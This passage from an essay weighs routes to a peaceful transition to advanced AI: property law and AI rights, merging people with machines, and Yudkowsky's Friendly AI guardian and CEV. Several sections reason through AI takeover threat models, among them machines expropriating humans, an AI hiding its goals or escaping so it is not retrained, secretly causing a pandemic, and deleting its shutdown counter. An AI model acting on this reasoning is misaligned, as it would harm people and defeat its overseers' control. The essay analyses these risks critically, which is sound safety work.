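In an exchange with Hanson on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan put the chance of the economy doubling every month at no more than one in a million, even if ems arrive. He argued that something as simple as zoning rules could prevent it, and that the faster an economy grows, the faster it runs into new obstacles. Hanson replied that people could have said the same before farming or industry, and that a city willing to clear the obstacles might come to dominate the world.

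Caplan is right to doubt the figure. Two past jumps are weak evidence of a trend, and a factory that can copy itself in weeks still needs land, ore and electricity. But his own figure of one in a million isn't calculated either. The peaceful route doesn't require monthly doubling, and slower growth would give people more time to acquire assets and adapt their laws.

### Growing richer while owning less

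A simple example shows how people can gain wealth and lose ground at the same time. Suppose humans own 90% of all capital and machines own 10%. Human capital grows at 20% a year and machine capital at 40%, both compounded continuously. After *t* years, the human share is

90e^(0.2*t*) / (90e^(0.2*t*) + 10e^(0.4*t*)).

| Years | Human wealth compared with the start | Human share of all capital |
|---|---|---|
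| 0 | 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 7 times | 55% |
| 20 | 55 times | 14% |
| 30 | 403 times | 2% |
| 40 | 2,981 times | 0.3% |

Machines own half of everything after 11 years. They might grow richer faster because they invest more skilfully or simply spend less. People could buy shares in the same companies and earn the same returns, but retired people live on their capital. If humans in the example spend 5% of their capital each year, it grows at only 15%, and after 20 years they are 20 times richer instead of 55 times and own about 6% of everything.

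People who were 55 times richer could buy a great deal of medicine, travel and manufactured goods, but much less land, because they would be bidding against machines with six times as much money. The same is true of anything else that depends on being richer than others, including political influence wherever money can buy it.

The average also obscures the position of people who own nothing, who would still have nothing after a 55-fold increase. Hanson advises readers to hold assets other than their ability to earn wages. He also told MIT IDE that everyone should have assets or insurance before the change starts, because it could then take as little as five years.

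For this future to stay peaceful, people must own assets or have a secure claim to transfers before their wages collapse. The law must also bind both machines and people, and machines must gain more by trading under that law than by seizing people's property.

### Why machines might not steal

The essay *Might law save us from uncaring AI* partly rejects its initial suspicion that law would protect people only while machines were about as weak as they are. It describes law as a promise by nearly everyone to side with whoever is under attack. A machine that wanted to rob humans would have to persuade machines holding most of the world's power to break that promise at once. Any machine it approached could report it, and the conspiracy would get easier to detect as it grew.

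Even a safe robbery would set a bad precedent, because any machine that joined in might belong to the next minority to be robbed. If humans own a share *h* of all capital, and the machines seize it and divide it in proportion to their own wealth, each machine's wealth is multiplied by 1/(1 − *h*). If each machine then has a chance *p* of losing everything in a later robbery, its expected wealth is (1 − *p*)/(1 − *h*) times what it was, so the robbery is profitable only if *p* is smaller than *h*. In year 20 of the example, a 14% chance of being a later victim is enough to deter the robbery, and in year 40 a 0.3% chance is enough. Machines would therefore have less to gain from robbing people as the human share shrank.

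This protection disappears if machines can rob humans without making one another nervous. The essay warns that a sharp line between people and machines would let machines rob humans as a special case. It suggests that people would be safer among many kinds of robots and human-robot mixtures, all under one legal system. Hanson likewise recommends mixing human and em institutions. Moravec's plan instead draws a very sharp line, with humans as voters and robot companies in bondage.

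History gives some reason to worry about such lines. European settlers in North America generally respected one another's title deeds while they took land from the people already living there. Hanson's own *Introduction* says that industrial society displaced almost all foragers, and he treats this as a guide to how new eras begin.

Hanson's answer is that ems also retire. Their minds become inflexible after a few centuries of experience, and they then run at much slower speeds. An em that helped to rob slow, unproductive humans would weaken the rules that will protect it in retirement. People today rarely kill or rob the old, and he thinks ems would hold back for similar reasons, especially if they shared banks, courts and friendships with humans. This is a good argument about ems, but it doesn't obviously apply to an AI that never ages and has no friends.

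Caplan doubts that property law would protect humans even from ems, because ems live so fast. He calculates that if each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year is around 40%. That assumes about 100 generations a year, each lasting only ten years of em life, since Hanson's typical em runs 1,000 times faster than a human. With 25-year generations the yearly risk is 18%, and if a generation is a century-long career it is about 5%. The 0.5% is only an illustration, but the problem is real, because a law could last for centuries of em time and still fail within one human year.

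In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan adds that the risk would probably grow as later ems lost any sense of kinship with humans, who would own most of the wealth at first and contribute nothing. He thinks humans would stay safely in charge of machines with robot-like minds. Hanson replied that he had offered a "reasonable hope" rather than a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would follow the em era.

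### Rights for machines

The law can't give AIs a reason to protect property if it doesn't let them own any. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that today's law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma. People can delete or alter an AI whenever they like, and an AI with its own goals has no legal way to stop them. Each side's best move is therefore to destroy the other or permanently remove its power. The following payoffs are illustrative, with the humans' score first.

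| | AIs leave humans alone | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Humans attack** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Yudkowsky's rival technology camps were in the same position, and fear of retaliation could sometimes keep them from breaking their truce. That fear is harder to rely on here, because a side that has lost all its power can't retaliate.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the basic rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades that benefit both, and an attacker would lose all later trades. If those trades are worth *t* to each side, mutual peace is worth 2 + *t* to each. Once *t* is greater than 1, each side does better by keeping the peace than by attacking a peaceful partner.

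Peace still requires some trust, because attacking remains the better response to an attack. If each side thinks there is a chance *q* that the other will attack, peace is the better choice only if *q* is less than (*t* − 1)/*t*. That limit is 50% when trade is worth 2 and 80% when it is worth 5, so valuable trade can keep the peace even between parties that trust each other very little.

But trade with humans may not stay valuable to AIs. At first an AI might need people to run power stations, repair data centres and enforce its contracts. If machines learn to do these jobs themselves, *t* falls towards zero for them and the original dilemma returns. The case for peace would then depend on Hanson's argument that machines would protect human property in order to protect their own.

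The researcher Matthew Barnett defends a similar policy in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He expects AIs with goals of their own to appear before any AI is strong enough to take over the world. Such an AI has good reason to escape or hide its goals, since its owners would otherwise change those goals. If it could earn money and own property, it could pursue its goals openly. Even an AI that wanted nothing but paperclips would usually do better to buy them than to steal them and risk deactivation. Barnett would keep some controls on AIs. He also thinks people would lose little by the policy if AIs turned out to be loyal, because the AIs could give their earnings back.

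A commenter on Barnett's essay replied that an AI will look for ways to cheat however the law is written. It might get many paperclips by owning property, but it might get more by also breaking the law in secret. The commenter thought human societies depend heavily on people's strong desire to fit in, which an AI may lack. Barnett answered by citing the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational states go to war because bargaining fails, not merely because their aims differ. If both sides lose something by fighting, there should be some deal that both prefer to war.

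The commenter then imagined an AI that could double its wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, with a 40% chance of getting caught. If getting caught costs it everything, its expected wealth after the gamble is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times what it has now, so only a chance of detection above 50% would deter it. A bargain to prevent the pandemic would amount to extortion, and the AI could demand more the next day. Barnett is probably right that most AIs would find most crimes unprofitable, but one profitable pandemic would be enough for a catastrophe. His paperclip example also assumes an AI of roughly human ability, which is easier to catch than a more capable one.

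Machine rights have another drawback. As long as only humans can own property, they own all capital, at least on paper. Once AIs can keep their earnings, machine capital starts to grow and the human share begins to fall, as in the example. The policy may make war less likely but also bring forward the day when people own very little.

### One machine or many

All these arguments assume there are many machines of comparable strength. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated that assumption on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts.

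Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries. He thought Douglas Engelbart, whose team worked on computers as tools for making better tools, had come closest to this. In 1968 the team astonished the profession by demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but within a few years Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson concluded that powerful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, so one project can't easily get far ahead of the rest. He also noted that farming and industry had spread to many competitors, mainly, he believed, because information leaked between them.

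Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion, so he thought the rise of the human brain was a better precedent than Engelbart. He added that an AI that took over the internet's poorly defended computers might then defend them against later AIs. He replied to the case for property law that a much stronger party need not respect property. He wrote in the debate that a mind in a superior position would dominate others under many possible goals, but not if its basic values counted against making people unhappy. On this view, people's safety depends on the AI's values, which Hanson had told people to worry about less.

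If one machine were that strong, Yudkowsky would be right. A thief normally risks a fight, the loss of future trade and damage to the laws that protect their own property. A machine far stronger than everyone else faces no serious fight and needs nothing that people sell. It doesn't need laws to protect its property, because nobody could take that property. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* concedes the point and says that an agent more powerful than the rest of the world combined already has its majority.

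The two men therefore disagreed mainly about how concentrated power would be. American AI companies have so far held only short leads over one another, which supports Hanson's view. But a lead of a few months might matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion, and the number of companies may overstate the number of independent parties. A million copies of one model could have the same goals and side with one another. If three models ran most of the world's machines, a conspiracy would require agreement among three parties rather than millions.

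Hanson suggested that anyone who feared a single winner should support measures that keep competitors close together, such as shared standards and anti-trust rules. Competitors could also own large stakes in one another, so that each would care less about who won. Such stakes might make the race less intense, but they are property, and would have value afterwards only if the winner chose to honour them.

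### Losing influence without a fight

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future even if no single machine takes over and every machine obeys the law. They say that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people. Companies needed workers and customers, and states needed taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose much of their reason to care what people want, and those that still put people first may lose out to competitors that don't.

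The losses can reinforce one another. If machines earn most of the money, their owners and operators can pay for more lobbying, and the resulting laws may help machines earn more. If machines also write most of what people read and watch, people may come to welcome the change. This can happen without any machine planning it or breaking a law. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent.

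One reply, suggested by Caplan's remarks about ems, is that people who own the machines could give the orders and let the machines do the work. Caplan thinks it is silly to say that workers dominate shareholders, and sees no reason to pity the owners of General Motors for not assembling cars themselves. But shareholders can control a company because they can understand its accounts, dismiss its managers and appeal to a court. If machines write the accounts, manage the company and argue the court cases, owners may be left with little more than a monthly payment. In the example, people would also be minority shareholders after 11 years.

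Another reply is that people will have their own AI advisers. A loyal adviser could read the accounts, warn its owner about a harmful law and suggest how to vote. This would help a great deal if the advisers were loyal and ordinary people could afford good ones. But waiting for human approval slows owners down just as it does software companies, so even people with excellent advisers may find it expensive to stay in charge.

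Pensioners seem to be a hopeful precedent. Most of them do no paid work, yet they vote in large numbers and governments are careful not to offend them. But today's workers expect to grow old, which gives them a personal reason to support generous pensions. Ems might share that interest, but most other machines wouldn't. Moravec also saw a limit to what voters could demand. Communities that taxed robot companies too heavily would drive them away, because somewhere else would always offer them land and raw materials for less.

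Moravec's examples of life without work were Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had used oil money and foreign labour to give their citizens health care, education and easy jobs within a generation. He was right that their citizens live comfortably, but all three countries are monarchies, and rulers funded by oil need their citizens' consent less than rulers funded by taxes. Norway combines oil wealth with a strong democracy, and it was already a democracy when it found the oil. This suggests that people should secure their political rights, as well as their assets, before machines make them rich. Norway is only a partial precedent, however, because its government still needs its citizens to work.

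## Peaceful change through merging people with machines

Moravec and Hanson expected people and machines to remain separate parties, with laws to keep the peace between them. Other writers hope to merge the two. If people become the superintelligence by adding machine intelligence to their own minds, there may be no separate party left to rob or rule them. Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of this route, expects in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that AI will become "an extension of ourselves" instead of a competitor.

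### Vinge's case for amplifying people

Vinge included enhanced humans among his four routes to the singularity, an approach he called intelligence amplification. He thought it was very likely much easier than building an AI from nothing, because humans already embody solutions to the hardest design problems. Developers can add to an existing mind instead of having to work out what a mind is and then build all of it. He also noticed that amplification was already happening, mostly without its developers recognising it. In 1993, he guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

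Many of the projects he suggested were modest, such as letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. He also discussed direct links to the brain. A link that carried only 100 bits per second would greatly help some stroke victims, and one through the optic nerve might carry about a million. But the faster link would need a huge web of precisely placed electrodes, and adding a new channel without giving up an existing sense would be harder still.

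The best outcome Vinge could imagine was for humans to become their own successors, so that knowledge of their roots would temper whatever injustice occurred. He doubted that this would be safe, partly because evolution has taught people to treat competition as deadly. A mind built from scratch might therefore be kinder than an amplified human. One of his reviewers added that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

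These doubts directly challenge the claim that merging leaves no sides, since humans already fight wars with one another. Kurzweil himself expects warfare to continue, with cyberweapons and microscopic robots. Merging could at most end the division between people and machines, and it would give people far more powerful ways to fight.

### Kurzweil's timetable

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expected engineers to work out how the brain thinks and use that knowledge to build human-level AI by 2029. Nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, would enter the brain through its capillaries and connect neurons to computers. The machine part of each mind would then grow every year, while the brain's capacity stayed the same. In a Q&A about the book, Kurzweil predicted that the machine part would predominate in the 2030s. He put the singularity at 2045, when progress would become too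 fast for unenhanced people to follow.

The 2024 book keeps both dates. Kurzweil now writes that in the 2030s people will connect the upper levels of their neocortex, the part of the brain responsible for abstract thought, to "virtual neurons" in the cloud.

In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts reconstructs the calculation behind the 2045 date. Kurzweil estimates that all living human brains together perform 10²⁶ calculations per second. He expects $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s. If the world then spends $10¹² a year on computing, it will buy 10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations per second, a billion times the human total.

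Computing power per dollar must double every six months to rise from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in about 15 years. The 2024 book gives a doubling time of about 16 months. At that rate, the same 30 doublings would take 40 years and the milestone would move to the 2070s, so the predicted date depends on growth speeding up.

His earlier milestones have fared unevenly.

| Expected date | Kurzweil's forecast | Position in December 2026 |
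|---|---|---|
| 2010s | Biotechnology can overcome most major diseases | Missed |
| About 2025 | The main breakthroughs in nanotechnology | Missed |
| 2029 | A machine passes the Turing test | On course, possibly early |
| 2030s | People connect their neocortex to the cloud | No device comes close |
| 2045 | The singularity | Open |

In the Turing test, judges exchange text messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that a machine will pass by 2029, and he has a $20,000 bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Most experts in a 2018 survey expected human-level AI much later, around 2060.

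Given what AI agents can already do in mathematics and freelance work, the forecast now looks good and may prove too cautious. The agents still fall short of professionals at many tasks, but Kurzweil anticipated this unevenness. He wrote that a machine able to pass the test would have to hide its superiority in many fields, because instant answers to hard mathematical problems would give it away.

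### AI has arrived before the implants

A peaceful merger depends more on the order of these events than on their dates. In a 2006 article, part of a collection that Tucker introduced in *The Singularity and Human Destiny*, Kurzweil expected the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology a few years before human-level AI. People would then have had the tools to merge with that AI when it arrived. The nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall replied that AI would come well before anyone could scan a brain neuron by neuron. He was right, since developers trained today's models on text and other data without a complete map of the brain.

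Hall also saw why this was dangerous. Kurzweil had hoped that engineers would model AI on human brains, so that it would share human morals and values. Hall thought this would be wise, but feared that developers would find a shortcut that lacked this safeguard.

The shortcut also weakens Kurzweil's argument that the machines will be human. In a dialogue in the 2005 book, the machine-breaker Ned Ludd asks how a marble-sized computer that outthinks humanity can be human. Kurzweil answers that it is human even if it isn't biological, and that extending our reach has always been part of human nature. Ludd replies that people must then be bacteria, since they evolved from them. Ludd's argument is stronger, because machines descended from humans won't necessarily care about them.

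Brain implants remain far behind what Vinge and Kurzweil propose. Neuralink, the best-known developer, reported 21 trial participants in January 2026. Its first recipient, who is paralysed, controlled a cursor at about 8 bits per second in 2024. At that speed he would need about 35 hours to send what Vinge's optic link would carry in one second. Implants that decode attempted speech have reached 78 words a minute, about half the pace of conversation. These devices read signals from the brain, but Kurzweil's plan also requires them to send complex thoughts into it.

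Kurzweil now expects superhuman AI to help engineer the interfaces. This is plausible, since machines are already good at design and at finding patterns in data, but surgeons would still have to test the devices in people for years, while unmerged people lived alongside a superhuman AI. They would be foolish to let it design devices that write to their brains unless they could trust it, and if they could, they would already have much of the safety that merging is meant to provide. Merging might therefore help to preserve peace between people and machines, but something else would have to establish that peace first.

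### The brain as the slow part

Even with excellent implants, the brain might soon contribute little. For example, the machine part of a mind might start out equal to the brain and double in capacity every year, the rate Kurzweil gave in 2005.

| Years after merging | Machine part compared with the brain | Brain's share of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 32 times | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 0.1% |
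| 20 | About 1 million times | 0.0001% |

The scenario in the 2024 book skips the early rows, because Kurzweil expects the machine part to have thousands of times the brain's capacity by the time people can connect to the cloud.

A small share of the thinking might be enough if the brain still made the final decisions, but waiting for the brain would limit a merged mind's speed. Amdahl's law applies here as it does in a laboratory. If the brain must handle one step in a hundred at its usual speed, the whole mind can run at most 100 times faster than the brain alone. To run a million times faster, it would have to use the brain for fewer than one step in a million. People who compete with faster minds would therefore want to rely on their brains less, just as software companies have a reason to remove steps that wait for human approval.

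In chess, teams of humans and computers like those Vinge proposed could for some years beat the best programs playing alone. Programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little and may weaken a program's play by overruling it.

A defender of merging can reply that the person would mainly contribute desires to the merged mind, rather than calculation. The neocortex already does much of its work to serve hunger, fear and affection, which depend heavily on older parts of the brain, and the machine part could serve the whole brain in the same way. This is a good reply, but it assumes that engineers know how to make a far more capable system serve a weaker one faithfully, which is the same problem that Friendly AI has to solve.

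### Whether the same person survives

Merging with machines benefits people only if they survive it. Kurzweil believes they will, because he thinks a person is a pattern. He writes that the body replaces almost all its particles every month, so only its pattern continues. Scientific American's *Would You Live Forever (If You Could)?* quotes his plan for a "gradual transfer" of intelligence and personality to the machine part.

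The argument for gradual transfer is based on replacing neurons one at a time. Replacing a single neuron with a device that does exactly the same job surely doesn't end a person's existence. If the same is true of every later replacement, the person must still exist when no neurons are left.

But small changes can add up. Taking one grain of sand from a heap leaves a heap, but if someone keeps taking grains, the heap will eventually be gone. Copies are also a problem for the pattern view. Kurzweil expects people to store backups of their minds. If someone runs a backup while the original person is still alive, two people have the same pattern, and killing the original would still be a death.

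In *One Half a Manifesto*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) rejects the idea that people are nothing but patterns of information. Some of his opponents call experience an illusion, and he answers that even an illusion is an experience. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that a machine can't have experiences. Trying the procedure wouldn't settle the matter either, because a perfect copy would remember being the original and would sincerely report that it had survived, whether or not it had.

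Kurzweil's plan also goes well beyond replacing neurons with exact equivalents, because it adds thousands of times more capacity. Vinge thought that a mind would have to keep growing to live indefinitely, since otherwise it would start to repeat itself like a tape loop. He asked of a mind that had grown great enough, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?" If it has very little, knowing its human origins may not do much to temper how it treats people who have not merged with machines.

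### Who could afford it

Merging would create a new division if only the rich could afford it. Kurzweil replies that new information technology is expensive only while it works badly. In 2005 he estimated that a product took about ten years to go from a luxury to something very cheap, and he expected this lag to fall to five years by 2015 and to two or three by 2025. He also pointed to AIDS drugs, whose price had fallen from tens of thousands of dollars per patient per year to about a hundred in poor countries.

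The lag can still matter a great deal if the product makes its owner more intelligent. If enhancements double in power every year, a ten-year lag makes the first buyers about 1,000 times as capable as the last. A five-year lag makes them 32 times as capable, and a lag of two and a half years about six times. If doublings speed up as the lag shrinks, the gap may not narrow at all. People with a sixfold advantage could use it to write laws that preserve their lead.

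Lanier feared that the ultra-rich and everyone else would become different species. He expected near-immortality to stay expensive because bad software would make biology hard to control. AI's progress in programming has weakened that part of his argument. But an implant also requires a surgeon, an operating theatre and years of care, whose prices don't halve every year.

### Who could refuse

Kurzweil expects people to reach the singularity through many small steps that each seem harmless. He notes that the plough also met objections and people used it anyway. But people could choose each step freely and still end up somewhere that few of them would have chosen. Richard Eckersley, a commentator in Tucker's collection, had asked audiences whether this kind of future inspired them, and almost nobody said yes.

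Kurzweil expects nanotechnology to meet the material needs of people who decline to merge with machines, however many there are. He is less reassuring about how enhanced minds will regard them, a question that another dialogue in the 2005 book raises but leaves open. A woman from 2004 asks whether the minds of the far future will see people like her as bacteria. An enhanced character from 2048 answers, "That's certainly not how I think of you," but another character points out that he comes from too early a stage to know.

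Long before then, people who refused might find it hard to earn a living. If an implant let one lawyer handle ten times as many cases for the same total fee, a lawyer without the implant could expect to earn about a tenth as much per case as before. Only someone with savings, a pension or rich relatives could easily resist this pressure, even though it isn't coercion in the strict sense. A real choice about merging therefore depends on the property and transfers that Moravec and Hanson's route was meant to provide.

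Other pressures would be coercive even in the strict sense. An army could order its soldiers to accept implants and punish those who refused, and rival armies would then have a reason to do the same. A different problem is that a person could receive an implant before birth, with no chance to refuse. Vinge suggested that a fast connection might work best if the electrodes were in place while the embryo's brain was still developing, though he proposed experiments only on animals.

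People might not be able to reverse their decision later, either. *How humans will achieve immortality by transcending biology*, an essay on LessWrong, describes an implant that slowly grows until it holds most of a person's consciousness. Someone who disliked its effects could have it removed early on, but perhaps not once it had become dominant. Under Kurzweil's plan to place the extra neurons in the cloud, whoever controlled the servers could also threaten to disconnect people from most of their own minds, which would be a more powerful threat than most governments can make today.

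### A religious vision or a forecast

Critics have seen the movement as a religion because of its hope of leaving the body behind and living indefinitely. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum* (2008), the science journalist John Horgan called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and compared it to the Christian rapture. He admitted that he would love to believe in it, but argued that the brain is far too complex for anyone to replicate in a computer soon. Lanier had earlier described the belief as an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the world.

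Kurzweil had already answered a similar charge from the writer George Gilder in 2005. Being a Singularitarian, he wrote, is "not a matter of faith but one of understanding". He had begun studying computing trends to decide when to launch his inventions, as The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* also describes. He believes his forecasts rest on measured exponential growth, which his critics miss because they expect progress to be linear.

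He is right that the growth is real. According to the 2024 book, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had in 2005. He had expected it to double every year, which over 18 years would have multiplied it by about 262,000, so his forecast was 23 times too high. But anyone can check it, which is a good reason to call it a forecast and not a prophecy. A resemblance to religion doesn't make a prediction false, and his prediction about 2029 may well come true.

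Horgan is right that much of the vision goes beyond the data. Kurzweil thinks the purpose of the universe is to move towards greater intelligence and knowledge, and he calls evolution a spiritual process that brings the world closer to the qualities people ascribe to God. Data on computing prices don't support these claims, or the idea that a person survives as a pattern. Kurzweil also has a personal stake in the dates he forecasts. He will be 97 in 2045, and his doctor wrote in 2006 that he took more than 200 supplement pills a day. This is a reason to look closely at his forecasts that depend on medicine and biology, where his record is worst, though it doesn't refute them.

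Horgan's argument about the brain's complexity has turned out to be a weak objection to AI, because engineers built capable machines without copying the brain. It is a stronger objection to merging people with machines, because an implant has to work with the brain a person already has. The trends Kurzweil measured are therefore much better evidence that powerful machines will arrive than that people will be able to merge with them.

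## Peaceful change under a benevolent machine guardian

Yudkowsky doubted that property law could restrain a mind far stronger than everyone else, and he expected AI to surpass people before people could upgrade themselves. He therefore wanted the first superintelligence to keep the peace. People would not need shares or a brain implant to be safe under such a guardian, but their safety would depend on the goals of one machine.

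### One guardian instead of many

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky used Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* to explain his distrust of a world with many superintelligences. Most of the novel's characters are uploads who live peacefully in separate communities called polises, and he complained that Egan never explains the peace. If each new superintelligence founded a polis and people joined whichever they liked, he argued, most of these minds might be good, but eventually an aggressor would appear and swallow everyone who wasn't already behind impregnable defences. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up.

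If each new superintelligence has a 1 in 52 chance of being an aggressor, there is a slightly better than even chance that at least one of the first 36 will be. A guardian that prevents rivals limits the risk to one such chance. But this comparison leaves out Hanson's argument that many law-abiding minds could unite against one aggressor, whereas nobody could restrain a lone guardian that turned out badly.

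Perfect defences wouldn't solve the problem either, because a ruler could then torture countless people inside his own polis and nobody could rescue them. Yudkowsky wanted a guardian that could step in anywhere.

### Friendliness as a goal

Yudkowsky held from the start that programmers couldn't rely on the AI being stupid or holding false beliefs, because it would outgrow both. They also had to assume that nobody could restrain it by force, so people would be safe only if the AI wanted them to be.

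Yudkowsky's design separates aims from the means of achieving them. He imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and send the cars there. Programmers wouldn't need to write a rule for every situation, as long as the AI had the right aim and got its facts right. He roughly summarised that aim as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity".

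The road dispute is easy to settle because both parties have the same aim. But two people can agree on every fact about assisted dying and still disagree about whether a doctor should help. Programmers can also state the AI's aim badly, so Yudkowsky wanted the AI to consider what they had meant and to correct its own idea of Friendliness.

As a makeshift safeguard, Yudkowsky proposed counting the AI's improvements to itself. An AI that normally makes 1,000 a day should stop improving itself and call the programmers after 50,000 unreviewed improvements, and shut down at 51,000. Separate code would force a shutdown at 51,050 if the AI hadn't shut itself down. The counter could miss a few very large improvements, and the AI might innocently delete the code as a bug. He wrote that beyond a certain point, a safeguard works only if the AI agrees with the reasons for it.

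He also thought a Friendly AI should probably become as powerful as it could, as fast as it could. People fear power because evolution gave humans a tendency to abuse it, and an AI did not evolve that way. But an AI that misunderstood its goal could still do enormous harm without being corrupt.

### The Transition Guide and the Sysop

Yudkowsky called the hoped-for result a Transition Guide, a Friendly AI with greater than human ability that would lead humanity through the singularity. It would have to decide whether to use its power at all. He expected it to become a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for the whole Solar System, but this was a prediction, not an instruction. If the AI found that nobody could safely hold all the power, Friendliness would require it to set up several independent civilisations.

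In Yudkowsky's sketch, the guide develops nanotechnology, turns itself into the Sysop and sweeps the Earth with microscopic machines. It then offers everyone the choice of becoming an upload and receiving a six-billionth of the Solar System, staying on Earth, or staying for a while to think about it. Someone who owned nothing before the singularity would be offered the same share as a billionaire.

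The Sysop would enforce few rules. People could do as they like with the matter they own, but anyone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get something like a computer's "illegal operation" message. Nobody could create a mind in order to torture it. Yudkowsky also suggested that anyone who creates a new citizen might have to give it enough matter and energy to live on, since uploads could otherwise copy themselves into poverty within seconds.

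He borrowed the word "pedestrians" for people who would rather stay as they are, and insisted that they keep their rights. He thought it fair to leave them the Earth if they made up at least as large a share of humanity as the Earth does of the Solar System's mass. That share is about one part in 333,000, so about 18,000 of the six billion people then alive would have been enough.

But pedestrians could refuse only the uploading, because the Sysop would watch over the Earth too, "utterly unobtrusive, one hopes", in case somebody built an AI to torment on a home computer. Its machines would also arrive before anyone was offered a choice. The Sysop therefore resembles a state with very few criminal laws, no elections and no way to leave. It would universally enforce the libertarian ban on initiating force, but through the kind of monopoly that anarcho-capitalists reject.

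### Asking what humanity would want

By 2004 Yudkowsky thought programmers had no right to choose the guardian's values for everyone else. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that the AI instead work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and act where those wishes agree. The proposal is usually known as CEV.

Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. Giving Fred box A because he asked for it wouldn't help him, since it's empty.

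The wishes of everyone alive go in, and the programmers' count for no more than anyone else's. Animals and future people have no direct say, although the living might decide to include chimpanzees, for example, at the next stage. The AI then models how each person's wishes would change in four ways:

- They know more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
- They think faster, or for longer, and notice better solutions.
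- They are more like the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also wants to be someone who doesn't hate, the AI leaves the killing out.
- They have grown up further together, so they have argued with one another and learned from it.

The AI only predicts these changes and doesn't alter anyone's actual mind. It also tracks how reliable its predictions are. "Spread" means that a person's future wishes are hard to predict, and "muddle" means that they contradict one another. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. Fred would agree as soon as he heard the explanation if the distance were short, but he wouldn't understand it at all if the distance were long.

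### An agreement and a conflict

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to weigh how strong and clear people's preferences were rather than follow a simple majority. He wrote that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled one held by 60%. He also thought that objections should count for more than support, so that it would be easier for the AI to prevent something than to impose it.

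He gave no formula, but a rough one could score each side by multiplying its number of people by the strength and clarity of their wish, each rated from 0 to 1. The objectors' score would then be doubled, and the AI would act only if the supporters' score was still higher.

In a hypothetical town of 100 people, 60 oppose disinfecting the water because they think the chemical is poisonous, and 40 are in favour. All of them want healthy children. The chemical is in fact safe, and the AI predicts that 95 would be in favour if they knew this. If everyone's wish has a strength of 0.8 and is perfectly clear, support is 95 × 0.8 = 76 and opposition, which counts double, is 2 × 5 × 0.8 = 8. The AI disinfects the water, even though most of the town currently opposes it.

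Suppose the same town then considers ending old age for all its residents. After every extrapolation, 55 want this and 45 believe that people ought to die when their time comes. Both sides feel strongly and know all the facts. Because objections count double, opposition is 90 against support of 55, and the AI does nothing. If objections and support counted equally, the proposal would win by 55 to 45. The outcome therefore depends on the weight given to objections, which somebody had to choose before the AI could consult the residents.

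The AI might discover that most people on both sides would accept letting each resident decide. Extrapolated humanity could also replace the voting rule. Within two days of drafting the essay, Yudkowsky had decided that the AI shouldn't start with weighting rules that would make such changes difficult. But it needs some rule for combining wishes before it can find out which rule people would prefer. He accepted that different starting rules might lead to different final ones, and did not mind as long as people would be happy to live with the result.

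In *Godseed*, Özkural (2014) objected that human preferences "contradict wildly and manifestly" and can't be made to agree. Yudkowsky thought that many disagreements come from mistakes about facts, and that hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. Israelis and Palestinians may want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King wanted much the same for everyone. This is plausible for wishes such as not starving, but less so for religion, where the same fact can't easily satisfy everybody and many people sincerely want others to share their faith.

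### What comes out, and who can stop it

The procedure produces new code to replace the original AI. The result could be another superintelligence, a constitution, a system for making laws, or nothing at all. Yudkowsky hoped for a small set of background rules that people could learn and understand, similar to laws of nature but without making everyone grow old. When a reader asked why humanity shouldn't improve itself instead of accepting a solution from outside, Yudkowsky replied that CEV would give people "a breathing space to grow up", after which they could vote directly.

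He proposed several safeguards:

- If people's wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI must not guess. It should leave the problem open, call a programmer or shut down.
- The programmers could appoint a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. The judge could stop the AI but not tell it what to do instead.
- If the answer is no, the programmers should get only about three attempts, so they can't keep changing the procedure until it produces the future they like.

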